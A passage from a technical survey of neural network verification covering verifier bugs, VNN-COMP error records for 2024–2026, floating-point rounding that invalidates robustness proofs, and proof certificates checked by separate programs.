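Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) describe the error in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. Marabou first computed limits on the network's values, much as DeepPoly does, then passed the conditions for a counterexample to the optimiser Gurobi. If Gurobi returned "infeasible", meaning that no input meets the conditions, Marabou reported "holds". On these networks, Gurobi could return "infeasible" even where counterexamples should exist. For transformers, the conditions contain products of variables, and Marabou's developers suspected a problem in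 how their program interacted with the part of Gurobi that handles such products. Zhou and colleagues report that the exact cause is still unknown.

A similar case occurred in 2026, when ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, returned "holds" on all 200 questions of the same benchmark. α,β-CROWN proved 123, and Vibecheck, the runner-up in the competition, proved 111. On the 100-class image classifiers, ACT proved only 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The judges had no counterexample to ACT's answers on the 200 questions, so ACT received full marks, and the rescaling cut α,β-CROWN's score on that benchmark to 61.5. ACT may use a much better method for transformers, but under the competition's rules, the judges cannot distinguish that from a repeat of the 2023 case.

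### Planting counterexamples that attacks miss

To address this problem, Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench, a set of 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. The inputs are lists of 10, 25 or 75 random numbers with random labels, and ε is 0.2 or 0.5. They kept the networks and inputs small so that many verifiers could handle them.

1. They drew 20 inputs and made sure that the regions around them did not overlap.
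2. For ten of the inputs, they picked a point in the region to serve as a counterexample. Each of its entries differs from the original by between 98% and 100% of ε, which puts the point close to a corner of the region.
3. They trained the network with two penalties. One pushes a wrong class ahead at the planted point, and the other pushes the correct class ahead at every point that an attack finds.
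4. They attacked the finished network much harder than during training, with 1,000 starting points of 5,000 steps each and with a second suite of attacks called AutoAttack, to weed out counterexamples that were not well hidden.

The two penalties conflict, and ordinary training could not satisfy both, but two changes solved this. The first penalty stops applying once the wrong class leads by 0.01, because a bigger lead makes the counterexample easier for an attack to find. The second covers the attack points from the last 300 rounds of training as well as the newest ones, because a network trained to resist new attack points tends to lose its resistance to earlier ones. In tests on one type of network, training against only the newest attack points left no hidden counterexamples.

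The final attacks and checks eliminated 54 of the 260 planted points. On two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the average distance from a planted counterexample to the nearest correctly classified point was below 0.001. The other ten inputs of each network have no planted counterexample, so that developers cannot simply assume every property is false.

### What the verifiers answered

Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou, giving each verifier 100 seconds per question. The table gives the number of false "holds" answers on the five networks where any occurred. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for splitting on neurons and the second for splitting on inputs.

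| Network | Planted | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh activation, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Marabou's 2023 version gave 29 false proofs, 19 of them about transformers, as in the competition. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, but neither could handle transformers, so neither could give false proofs about them. The same applies to PyRAT on the average-pooling and tanh networks, about which it proved nothing, even where no counterexample had been planted.

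The faults also affect answers that may be true. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT answered "holds" on 70% to 75% of the average-pooling questions without a planted counterexample. Many of those properties may well hold, but the answers are no evidence of it because the calculation behind them was wrong.

### The fault in auto_LiRPA

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from the same bug in auto_LiRPA, an open-source library that both tools use to compute CROWN-style bounds for many types of layer. The bug affected average pooling layers, which replace each block of neighbouring values with their average. The library treated the kernel size (the width of the block) and the stride (how far the block moves before the next average) as equal.

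If an average-pooling layer with a kernel size of 2 receives a row of four values a, b, c and d, a stride of 2 gives the outputs (a + b)/2 and (c + d)/2. With a stride of 1, the blocks overlap and the layer also outputs (b + c)/2. A verifier that always uses a stride of 2 omits this middle average when the network specifies a stride of 1. The bounds it computes may be valid, but they apply to a different network from the one the user supplied.

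The library gave no error message when its assumption failed. Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to the library's developers, who fixed the bug, and both verifiers were then updated to the corrected version. The theory behind CROWN was correct, so reading it would not have revealed the bug.

### How large a bug the test can miss

Zhou and colleagues tested how sensitive SoundnessBench is by deliberately introducing bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. They either shrank the region and the limits on the hidden neurons, or made branch and bound discard a random share of its new cases at every step. On the four networks they used, the first false "holds" appeared only when they shrank the limits by at least 26% or discarded at least 38% of new cases. Good results on SoundnessBench are therefore weak evidence that a verifier has no bugs, though a single false "holds" proves that it has one.

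Other checks can find bugs even when the property is true. ACT can run the network on sample inputs and compare its internal values with the limits the verifier computed for them. A single value outside its limits proves that the limits are wrong. Given a failing case, the program DelBugV can shrink the network to a much smaller one that still triggers the bug, which helps developers locate it.

### Questions with known answers

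Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester designed the SAT ReLU benchmark, which encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas as neural networks, so that people can know the right answers without an attack or a second verifier. Ordinary logic solvers can easily settle formulas this small, and they share no code with neural network verifiers. Each network has one hidden layer and two outputs. The first output reaches 1 when the input satisfies every clause, and the second is positive whenever any input value lies strictly between 0 and 1. A counterexample needs a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0, so one exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

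In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, answered all 100 questions correctly. This is good evidence that they handle ReLUs and case splitting correctly. The questions would not have exposed the faults in auto_LiRPA and Marabou, because the networks they use contain no pooling or products of computed values.

The benchmark also requires counterexamples to be exact. If an attack finds the right solution but stops at 0.9999 instead of 1, the input it submits is invalid. This may explain some of the 14 errors that SuperSimple, the deliberately basic verifier, made on the benchmark in 2026. SobolBox made 33 errors on it in 2025. Its 2026 version has a separate search for yes-or-no inputs that rounds its samples, and it found 49 of the 50 solutions and made no errors.

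### The record in 2025 and 2026

α,β-CROWN won in both years, as it had in 2024. The table shows how many incorrect results the judges counted for each tool in the last two years, on the benchmarks that at least half of the teams had voted for. In 2026 these contained 3,373 questions. A dash means that the tool did not take part.

| Tool | Errors 2025, zero tolerance | Errors 2025, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | Errors 2026 | Correct answers 2026 | Place 2026 |
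|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 0 | 3,108 | 2 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2,679 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 | 2,637 | 4 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 | 1,991 | 5 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 | 1,776 | 6 |
| Bright | – | – | 0 | 2,048 | 7 |
| n2v | – | – | 0 | 1,677 | 8 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 | 1,551 | 9 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 | 1,378 | 11 |
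| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 | 559 | 12 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 | 254 | 13 |

The table has two columns for 2025 because some counterexamples broke the property on the machine where a tool found them but not when the judges reran them on other hardware, which rounded the numbers differently. The judges had not met this problem before. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published one set of results with zero tolerance, where a counterexample had to break the property exactly when the judges replayed it, and another with a small tolerance, where it could miss by up to 10⁻⁶.

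The small tolerance changed the ranking only by swapping nnenum and NNV in fifth and sixth place, but it added many errors. All the added errors were "holds" answers that had earned points under zero tolerance, while the number of credited "violated" answers stayed the same for every tool. Counterexamples that narrowly missed must therefore have earned points for the tools that found them under both scorings, but counted against tools that answered "holds" only under the small tolerance.

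As a result, two tools could both receive credit for contradictory answers to the same question. On safeNLP, which had 1,080 questions, α,β-CROWN received credit for 647 "violated" answers and SobolBox for 795 "holds" answers, so both received credit on at least 362 of the same questions. On the 200 questions about 100-class image classifiers, NNV received credit for 190 "holds" answers and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples, an overlap of at least 19. That minimum equals the number of errors that NNV gained under the small tolerance.

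Ladner and colleagues changed the rules for 2026. A counterexample's input must now lie inside the region with no tolerance, and the judges compute the output with one fixed version of the software. If that output breaks the property, the counterexample refutes every "holds" answer to that question. If the output falls short of breaking the property by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but tools that answered "holds" receive no penalty. Two contradictory answers can therefore still both score, but no longer because an input lies outside the region.

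### Bugs and boundary cases

The published totals combine false "holds" answers with "violated" answers whose counterexample was invalid or missing, although the two have very different consequences for safety. Agate, for example, had 955 errors, and its developer traced the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared them for output. The judges penalised Agate 46 times on ACAS Xu, where 47 properties are violated, and 661 times on safeNLP, where 662 are violated. Agate had almost certainly found the violations but reported the wrong inputs, which would not have led anyone to trust an unsafe network.

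NeuralSAT's 86 errors on safeNLP probably have a similar explanation. The tool made no errors on that benchmark in 2025, and both competition reports list the same version of its code. The most obvious change is the stricter check on inputs, so many of the 86 may be counterexamples that lie just outside the input region.

Some errors come from a tool's method rather than a mistake in its code. SobolBox, for example, bases its "holds" answers on samples. Most of the 382 errors it gained under the small tolerance are probably real, since no other tool proved more than 433 of the safeNLP properties. Its error count fell to two in 2026, largely because it answered "holds" only 204 times, down from 1,122. NNV offers a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain how it "verified" 190 image-classifier properties when α,β-CROWN could prove only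 100.

The strongest sign of a bug is a "holds" verdict on a property that is false by a clear margin, especially if the error recurs on one type of layer. The average-pooling errors fit this description. They appeared with every random seed that Zhou and colleagues tried, and were traced to a specific wrong assumption in the code. If the verdict on a counterexample depends on a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ or on the choice of processor, the verifier may have reasoned correctly about the idealised network, while the computed network gives a slightly different result.

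In some cases, it is unclear whether a bug caused the wrong verdict. In 2025, α,β-CROWN received credit for counterexamples to all 50 SoundnessBench questions in the competition, while NeuralSAT answered "holds" on 12 of them and CORA on 18. The error counts for NeuralSAT and CORA rise by exactly 12 and 18 under the small tolerance, very likely because of these answers. The totals aren't enough to determine whether the tools had a bug or the counterexamples were borderline. α,β-CROWN's only error in 2026 was also on SoundnessBench, which its own team had proposed for the competition.

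### What agreement between tools proves

The competition relies on running a second verifier as a safeguard, but the value of this check depends on how much the two programs have in common. When α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT split on neurons, both gave the same wrong verdict on all nine planted counterexamples in the second average-pooling network because both called the same faulty library. PyRAT, which computes its own bounds, left all nine undecided, so a vote among the three tools would have upheld the wrong verdict.

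Verifiers share other components too. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Vibecheck and Bright all list Gurobi among the software they use. Until 2026, each team had to write its own parser for the competition's property files, and the tools differed subtly in what they accepted. The new version of the format has a precise grammar and ready-made parsers, which should keep tools from interpreting the same file differently. But a bug in a popular parser could now make several verifiers prove the same wrong property.

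Agreement between verifiers is much stronger evidence when their methods and code are separate. On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN uses linear bounds, PyRAT uses zonotopes and nnenum uses star sets, and in 2025 all three proved 139 properties. A coding mistake would have to occur independently in all three programs to produce the same false proof. Vibecheck matched this result in 2026. Its developers at Stony Brook University had an AI model, Claude, write the program over two months. It gave more than 3,000 correct answers in 2026 and no known wrong ones, but this record covers only errors that another tool's counterexample could expose. For the hundreds of properties that few tools can prove, there is often no other tool's result to compare with. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require every "holds" verdict to come with a proof that a separate program could check.

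## Rounding errors that invalidate a verifier's proof

A verifier whose code has no bugs can still wrongly report that a property holds, because floating-point arithmetic rounds the result of almost every calculation to a fixed number of significant digits. The 64-bit format keeps about 16 decimal digits, and the 32-bit format that most neural network software uses by default keeps about seven.

For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits stores 1,000 + 1 as 1,000, because 1,001 needs four. If it then subtracts 1,000, the result is 0, but if it subtracts 1,000 before adding the 1, the result is 1.

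### Three computations

A proof about a neural network involves three computations that are easy to mistake for one another.

- The real-arithmetic network is the exact function f, computed without rounding. Soundness theorems are usually about this function.
- The verifier calculates limits on f, or passes the problem to a solver, and normally rounds along the way.
- The deployed network rounds too, often in a different order or precision from the verifier.

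Rounding errors in either the verifier or the deployed network can invalidate a proof. The verifier's errors can lead it to "prove" something false about the real-arithmetic network, and the deployed network's errors can break a property that the real-arithmetic network has.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of rounding that invalidates a correct proof. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003, so a proof that SoftSign never decreases does not hold for the program that computes it.

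### How a solver's tolerance can hide a counterexample

Optimisation solvers such as Gurobi use tolerances to cope with rounding. For example, a solver may accept a point that violates a constraint by less than 10⁻⁶. This does little harm in verification, because at worst it produces a false counterexample, which can be caught by running the network on it. A tolerance for discarding cases is more dangerous, because the solver could discard a case that contains a real counterexample.

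The two-ReLU network from the earlier worked example has a maximum output of 2, at x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the property y ≤ 1.9999995 is false. Suppose the verifier uses a solver to search for an input with y above 1.9999995, and the solver discards any case whose upper limit is less than 10⁻⁶ above that target. After the splits, every case has an upper limit of 2, which is only 5 × 10⁻⁷ above the target. The solver discards them all and reports "infeasible", so the verifier returns "holds".

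Violations within a solver's tolerance rarely matter in practice, but rounding can cause errors much larger than the tolerance. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵⁴ + 1 − 2⁵⁴ gives 0 instead of 1. If a counterexample requires this value to be at least 1/3, the solver computes a shortfall of 1/3, far more than any reasonable tolerance, and rejects a valid counterexample.

### A network built to mislead MIPVerify

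Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network around this calculation. Their target was MIPVerify, a complete verifier that translates the question into a mixed-integer program. The network has one input x between 0 and 1, and its central neuron computes

C = ReLU(ωB − ω + 1), with ω at least 2⁵⁴.

For x up to 0.5, an earlier neuron makes B equal to 1, so C is 1 and the network outputs the first class. Above 0.5, B drops below 1, C becomes 0, and the network outputs the second class.

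Zombori and colleagues used MIPVerify to check whether a network gives every input from 0 to 1 the same class as x = 0.75. Any x below 0.5 is a counterexample, but the solver lost a 1 to rounding when computing a sum in the network, and reported "infeasible", meaning that no counterexample exists. They tried 8,500 combinations of weights with each of three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK), and every answer was wrong. The network itself added the 1 last and computed the sum correctly, so the proof was false even for the network in real arithmetic.

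They then inserted this neuron as a hidden switch in a handwritten-digit classifier. If the top-left pixel, which is black in every image of the dataset, is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier shifts its answer to the next digit. With ε = 0.1, every test image has a counterexample, so the true error rate within the region is 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as without the switch. A weight of 2⁵⁴ is easy to spot, but the method also worked when they spread it over 20 or 50 layers.

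As a defence, Zombori and colleagues randomly changed every weight by up to one part in a billion. The two large terms then no longer cancel exactly and usually leave a remainder in the millions, which makes the 1 irrelevant. A negative remainder keeps the switch off permanently, while a positive one leaves it working but lets the verifier detect it. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%. In a perturbed classifier whose switch still worked, MIPVerify found the problem on 98.3% of test images. Zombori and colleagues offer this only as a defence against their own construction and expect that other networks could exploit rounding differently.

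Other verifiers were also tested briefly. On the classifier with the switch, Neurify returned "holds" for all 1,000 images, nnenum for 180 of 980, and RefinePoly, which combines DeepPoly's bounds with a mixed-integer solver, for 33 of 980. Neurify's bounds included infinite and undefined values, so a bug may have caused its errors. ReluVal, which widens its intervals to allow for rounding, gave the right answer on the one-input network but could not read the classifier. Because it widens them by a fixed amount, it might still give a wrong answer on a different network.

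### Wrong proofs about trained networks

Rounding can also invalidate proofs about networks that nobody designed to deceive a verifier. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained robust classifiers for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, then dimmed a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove the network robust around it. They found the point in the region around the dimmed image where the correct class had the smallest lead, then tried random changes of about 10⁻⁷ until rounding changed the network's classification.

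They used 32 images from each dataset and five ways of running the same network in PyTorch, a standard software library. In 82 of the 320 cases (16 for digits and 66 for photographs), they found a counterexample to a property that MIPVerify had "proved". Winograd, a fast method of computing convolutions, accounted for 32 of the 82. It rounds less accurately than the other four methods, which accounted for 8 to 18 each.

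In the examples Jia and Rinard print, the wrong class leads by between about 10⁻⁷ and 7 × 10⁻⁴. These are real violations, but finding them took a deliberate search at the edge of what the network could withstand. Known counterexamples in ordinary benchmarks are less sensitive to rounding. Manino and colleagues translated networks from two competition benchmarks into 32-bit C code and reran the counterexamples to 208 violated properties, and all but two of the properties were still violated. This check does not show how many "holds" verdicts would survive the same translation.

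Looser bounds can prevent false proofs by accident. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the dimmed ones, so it produced no false proofs for the dimmed images. To get a false proof from CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to build a special network. CROWN merges consecutive layers when the ReLUs between them are always active, and this changes the rounding. They set one neuron so close to zero that CROWN "proved" it inactive, although it became slightly positive when the network ran. This changed the class because the competing output was only 10⁻⁷. They found counterexamples with all five implementations.

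In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) started with unmodified test images and moved each one towards another class in tiny steps until the network's answer changed. They measured the distance moved and tested whether a verifier would certify the network as robust up to that distance. β-CROWN wrongly certified robustness for 53 of 2,078 images on a network with a single hidden neuron. A mixed-integer verifier using Gurobi wrongly certified it for 1,531 of 9,671 images (15.83%) on a normally trained network with 100 hidden neurons.

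Some of these inputs may lie just outside the region, and so not be true counterexamples, because Jin and colleagues also rounded when measuring the distance. When they instead used a guaranteed upper limit on the distance for linear classifiers of digits, their highest success rate fell from 23.24% to 0.16%. They did not repeat this stricter test for neural networks, so the 15.83% may be a considerable overestimate.

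### Certificates based on random noise

Randomized smoothing gives a statistical guarantee instead of bounding each layer. It adds random noise to an input many times, often 100,000, and returns the class the network chooses most often. If the network chooses that class with probability at least p under normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, no change to the input shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the majority, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Since p is estimated from a sample, users accept a small chance of error, typically 0.1%, but Jin and colleagues found apparent counterexamples in up to 21.11% of their attempts on digit images. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) explains how rounding can undermine the method. The theory assumes that noisy versions of two nearby inputs overlap heavily,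 but the last digits of a rounded sum can indicate which input the computer started from. Voráček and Hein wrote a one-line classifier that uses those digits and received a certified radius of 1.26 despite a counterexample at distance 0.82. Their repair rounds noisy values to whole brightness levels, drawing each level directly from probabilities computed with as many digits as necessary. This reduced the certified radius in the example to 0.6, which is correct. The repaired method took 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image when all images shared the same noise samples and 31.70 seconds when they did not, compared with 9.82 seconds for the standard method. The repair barely changed the results on the ordinary classifiers they tested.

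### Outward rounding

The most direct remedy is for the verifier to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In three-digit arithmetic, 1,000 + 1 then becomes the range from 1,000 to 1,010, and subtracting 1,000 leaves the range from 0 to 10. That range is much wider than necessary but contains the correct answer, 1. A verifier that uses it might have to return "unknown", but it cannot conclude that the result is 0.

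Replacing each operation with its outward-rounded version and reporting the lower end of the resulting range protects a certified radius from rounding errors. Jin and colleagues proved that this works for any certified radius that is sound in exact arithmetic. On random linear classifiers, it cut the success rate of their attack from over 50% to zero.

Subtracting a fixed safety margin from the radius is simpler but gives no such guarantee, because the error varies with the network and the input. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers with counterexamples more than 0.1 inside the computed radius. With inputs of about 3.3 × 10⁹, the error in the radius grew to the order of 1,000. For the same reason, Jia and Rinard warn against proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and then claiming it only for ε = 0.09999.

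Outward rounding can add a lot of running time because the processor has to switch between rounding up and rounding down. PyTorch, which many verifiers use to run on GPUs, also has no way to set the rounding direction. PyRAT therefore offers sound rounding only on CPUs.

*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) compared several tools on nine questions from the SAT ReLU benchmark, whose networks encode logic formulas with known answers. Each tool had five minutes per question and ran with its built-in attacks switched off, so it had to rely on its main search.

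| Tool | Correct | False "holds" | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Marabou | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| PyRAT on a CPU, sound rounding | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT on a GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| α,β-CROWN on a CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN on a GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |

Counterexamples on this benchmark have no margin, so even a tiny rounding error can exclude them. Tsao and Talbot attribute the false answers to rounding, but they did not trace the errors to a particular operation. Nine questions are also a small sample. α,β-CROWN got its perfect competition score on this benchmark with its attack and a mixed-integer solver switched on. NeuralSAT and Marabou made no errors here either, but neither guarantees sound rounding, so their answers could be wrong on other networks.

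JET, Tsao and Talbot's own program, uses outward rounding on both CPUs and GPUs. It is a constraint solver that treats each of the network's calculations as a condition linking several ranges of values. It narrows these ranges both forwards from the inputs and backwards from the output that a counterexample would need. If a range becomes empty, the input region contains no counterexample. Otherwise, JET runs the network on the region's midpoint and, if that is not a counterexample, splits the region in two. JET gave two correct answers, both counterexamples, and proved none of the true properties in the time allowed. Its ranges are plain intervals, which are loose, and the number of conditions grows quickly with the size of the network.

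### Exact arithmetic and rounding inside the model

A verifier could avoid rounding by computing with exact fractions, since every floating-point weight is a fraction. But the numerators and denominators get longer with each multiplication, and Katz and colleagues rejected this option for Reluplex because it was too slow. Jia and Rinard add that the setup calculations, such as those for the limits on each neuron, would also have to be exact. Even then, the proof would apply only to the network as computed in real arithmetic, and they knew of no deep-learning library that runs networks without rounding.

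A mixed-integer program can instead allow for the deployed network's rounding. For a layer that computes z = Wv + b, it replaces the equation with

Wv + b − δ ≤ z ≤ Wv + b + δ,

where δ is an upper limit on the layer's rounding error. Every value that the rounded layer can produce now satisfies the conditions. If the solver also rounds safely, "infeasible" rules out counterexamples for both the real-arithmetic and the deployed network. Jia and Rinard consider safe rounding in the solver more practical than exact arithmetic. The drawbacks are looser bounds, because the extra room adds up from layer to layer, and a proof that depends on how the network runs. A switch to Winograd convolution or 16-bit numbers can make δ too small.

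Another option is to design the network so that rounding errors can be removed. If all weights and values passed between layers are multiples of 0.1, their exact products and the sums of those products are multiples of 0.01. As long as the accumulated error stays below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01 recovers the exact result. The verifier and the deployed network then agree, but developers have to train the network under this restriction. Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied robust training much less for such networks than for ordinary ones.

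Finally, one can verify the program that runs the network, including every rounding step. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of C code with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Given 15 minutes of processor time for each piece, the verifiers answered 11% correctly on average and 3% incorrectly. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

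## Proof certificates checked by a second program

A proof certificate records a verifier's proof that a property holds, in enough detail for a separate, much simpler program, the proof checker, to confirm each step. Without a certificate, users have nothing to check when the verifier returns "holds", whereas anyone can check a "violated" verdict by running the network on the counterexample. A bug or rounding error in the verifier can still make a proof wrong, but the checker should then reject it.

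### A certificate for the two-ReLU network

The earlier worked example had two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. It computed z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, then h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂), and finally the output y = h₁ + h₂. Branch and bound proved y ≤ 2.5 by splitting the problem into three cases. A certificate for this proof records how the assumption that y is at least 2.5 leads to a contradiction in each case.

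If both ReLUs are active, the whole network reduces to five linear equations:

- x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = 0
- x₁ − x₂ − z₂ = 0
- z₁ − h₁ = 0
- z₂ − h₂ = 0
- h₁ + h₂ − y = 0

The five equations sum to 2x₁ − y = 0. Since x₁ is at most 1 and y is at least 2.5, the left-hand side is at most 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and can never equal 0, so this case contains no counterexample. The certificate for the case consists of five multipliers, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), one for each equation. The checker multiplies the equations by these numbers, adds them up, and replaces each variable with the bound that makes the sum largest. If the result is negative, the checker has confirmed that the case contains no counterexample.

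| Case | Sum of the multiplied equations | Largest value of the left-hand side |
|---|---|---|
| First ReLU inactive | h₁ + h₂ − y = 0 | 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Both active | 2x₁ − y = 0 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| First active, second inactive | x₁ + x₂ + h₂ − y = 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

The limit h₂ ≤ 2 in the first row doesn't follow from adding equations, because the second ReLU is still undecided there. The certificate can record the limit as a lemma, with multipliers that prove z₂ ≤ 2 and the name of a rule that derives h₂ ≤ 2 from that bound. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

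The three cases form a tree. The root splits on the first ReLU, and its active branch splits on the second. Each active branch adds the constraints h = z and z ≥ 0, and each inactive branch adds h = 0 and z ≤ 0. The checker confirms that every split has both branches, so it would reject the certificate if the verifier had skipped a case.

### Farkas' lemma

Suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. This is Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, adapted it to the form that neural network verifiers use. Let V be the list of all variables, A the matrix of the equations, and l and u the lower and upper bounds. Exactly one of two things is true:

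1. Some V satisfies A·V = 0 and l ≤ V ≤ u.
2. Some list of multipliers w makes wᵀ·A·V negative for every V between l and u.

The checker uses only the easy half of the lemma, which says that a w of the second kind rules out a solution. This holds because if A·V were 0, then wᵀ·A·V would be 0 too. The harder half guarantees that the verifier can always find such a w when there is no solution. Finding w may take a long run of the simplex method, but checking it takes little computation. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that checking time grows only linearly with the number of non-zero entries in A and the length of the fractions involved.

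The lemma covers one leaf of the tree, and a hard property may need a huge number of leaves. Isac and colleagues point out that if every true property had a certificate of polynomial size, NP would equal coNP. Most computer scientists expect that the two are not equal, though this is unproven, so some true properties probably have no short certificate of any kind.

### Certificates from Marabou

Isac and colleagues added proof certificates to Marabou and knew of no earlier neural network verifier that produced them. The simplex method multiplies and adds equations, so Marabou can get the vector of multipliers w by tracking how much of each original equation has gone into each new one.

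Bound tightening is harder to record. A single run can tighten bounds many thousands of times, each step building on earlier ones, and most of these steps may play no part in the final contradiction. Marabou therefore stores only two lists of multipliers per variable, one for its current upper bound and one for its current lower bound. It rewrites a list whenever the bound changes, so that the list always shows how to derive the bound directly from the original bounds. The memory needed depends on the number of variables and equations but not on the number of tightenings.

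Isac and colleagues used Marabou to check four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, and it proved 113 of the 180 cases. Recording certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than finding the proofs. The certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 each. The checker rejected 77 leaves across 16 certificates. Isac and colleagues then passed these leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which proved each of them in under 20 seconds. Marabou's verdicts were therefore correct, and the errors in its certificates probably came from rounding.

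The 5.7% figure may understate the overhead. Marabou ran without the tightening methods whose steps it could not yet record, and a verifier that lacks them may need more splits. It did run its preprocessing step, but the certificates don't cover that step. Two years later, *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reported that certificates still worked with only some of the program's features.

Certificates can be large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a way to remove proof steps that did not contribute to the result. The best version of the method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

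Later versions of Marabou test each list of multipliers before writing it to the certificate. If a list fails, Marabou marks the leaf as delegated and leaves it to an outside solver with more stable arithmetic. *PICID* (2025) translates Marabou's proofs into Alethe, a format that SMT solvers already use, so existing software can check them.

### Checkers with correctness proofs of their own

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's first checker was written in C++ and used floating-point arithmetic. The checker was much smaller than the verifier, but it could make the same kinds of errors. Developers can reduce this risk by using a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove that the checker never accepts a false certificate.

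Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, did this for Marabou's certificates. Imandra is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so the program that runs is the same one that the theorem is about. It also computes with exact numbers. The theorem states that if the checker accepts a tree, the conditions at its root have no solution. The proof has two parts:

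- At a leaf, the easy half of Farkas' lemma shows that the multipliers rule out a solution.
- At a split, any solution must fall into one of the two branches, so if neither branch has a solution, the whole has none.

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on a collision-avoidance network with 137 ReLUs and a robot controller with 32. They used only the 456 certificates smaller than 5 megabytes, and both the Imandra checker and the C++ checker accepted all of them. Even for the small robot controller, 33 of 213 certificates exceeded that limit.

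| Average time per property | Collision avoidance | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou finds the proof | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

The verified checker thus took more than four times as long as the original search and about 900 to 8,000 times as long as the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute part of the difference to exact arithmetic and part to storing vectors as simple lists, which better data structures could replace. They also switched off the lemmas Marabou derives from ReLUs, so these tests don't show how the checker would perform with Marabou's full set of methods.

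*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines neural networks inside the proof assistant Lean. Outside solvers can supply bounds for each part of a network, and a checker in Lean recomputes them and accepts only those that match. Some applications leave more of the proof to the outside solver than others. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) includes proofs in Rocq, another proof assistant, that account for rounding.

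### Certificates from GPU verifiers

Most leading verifiers have been developed without certificates, which the yearly competition does not yet require. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025) describe the work on Marabou as the only earlier proof checking for neural networks. By that account, tools such as PyRAT, CORA, NNV and nnenum had none.

According to the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, ten of the 13 tools in 2026 ran on machines with a GPU. A GPU verifier such as α,β-CROWN proves a case by computing a bound, and the slopes α and multipliers β used to compute that bound could in principle serve as its certificate. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes such a format, in which any solver could export its multipliers as exact fractions.

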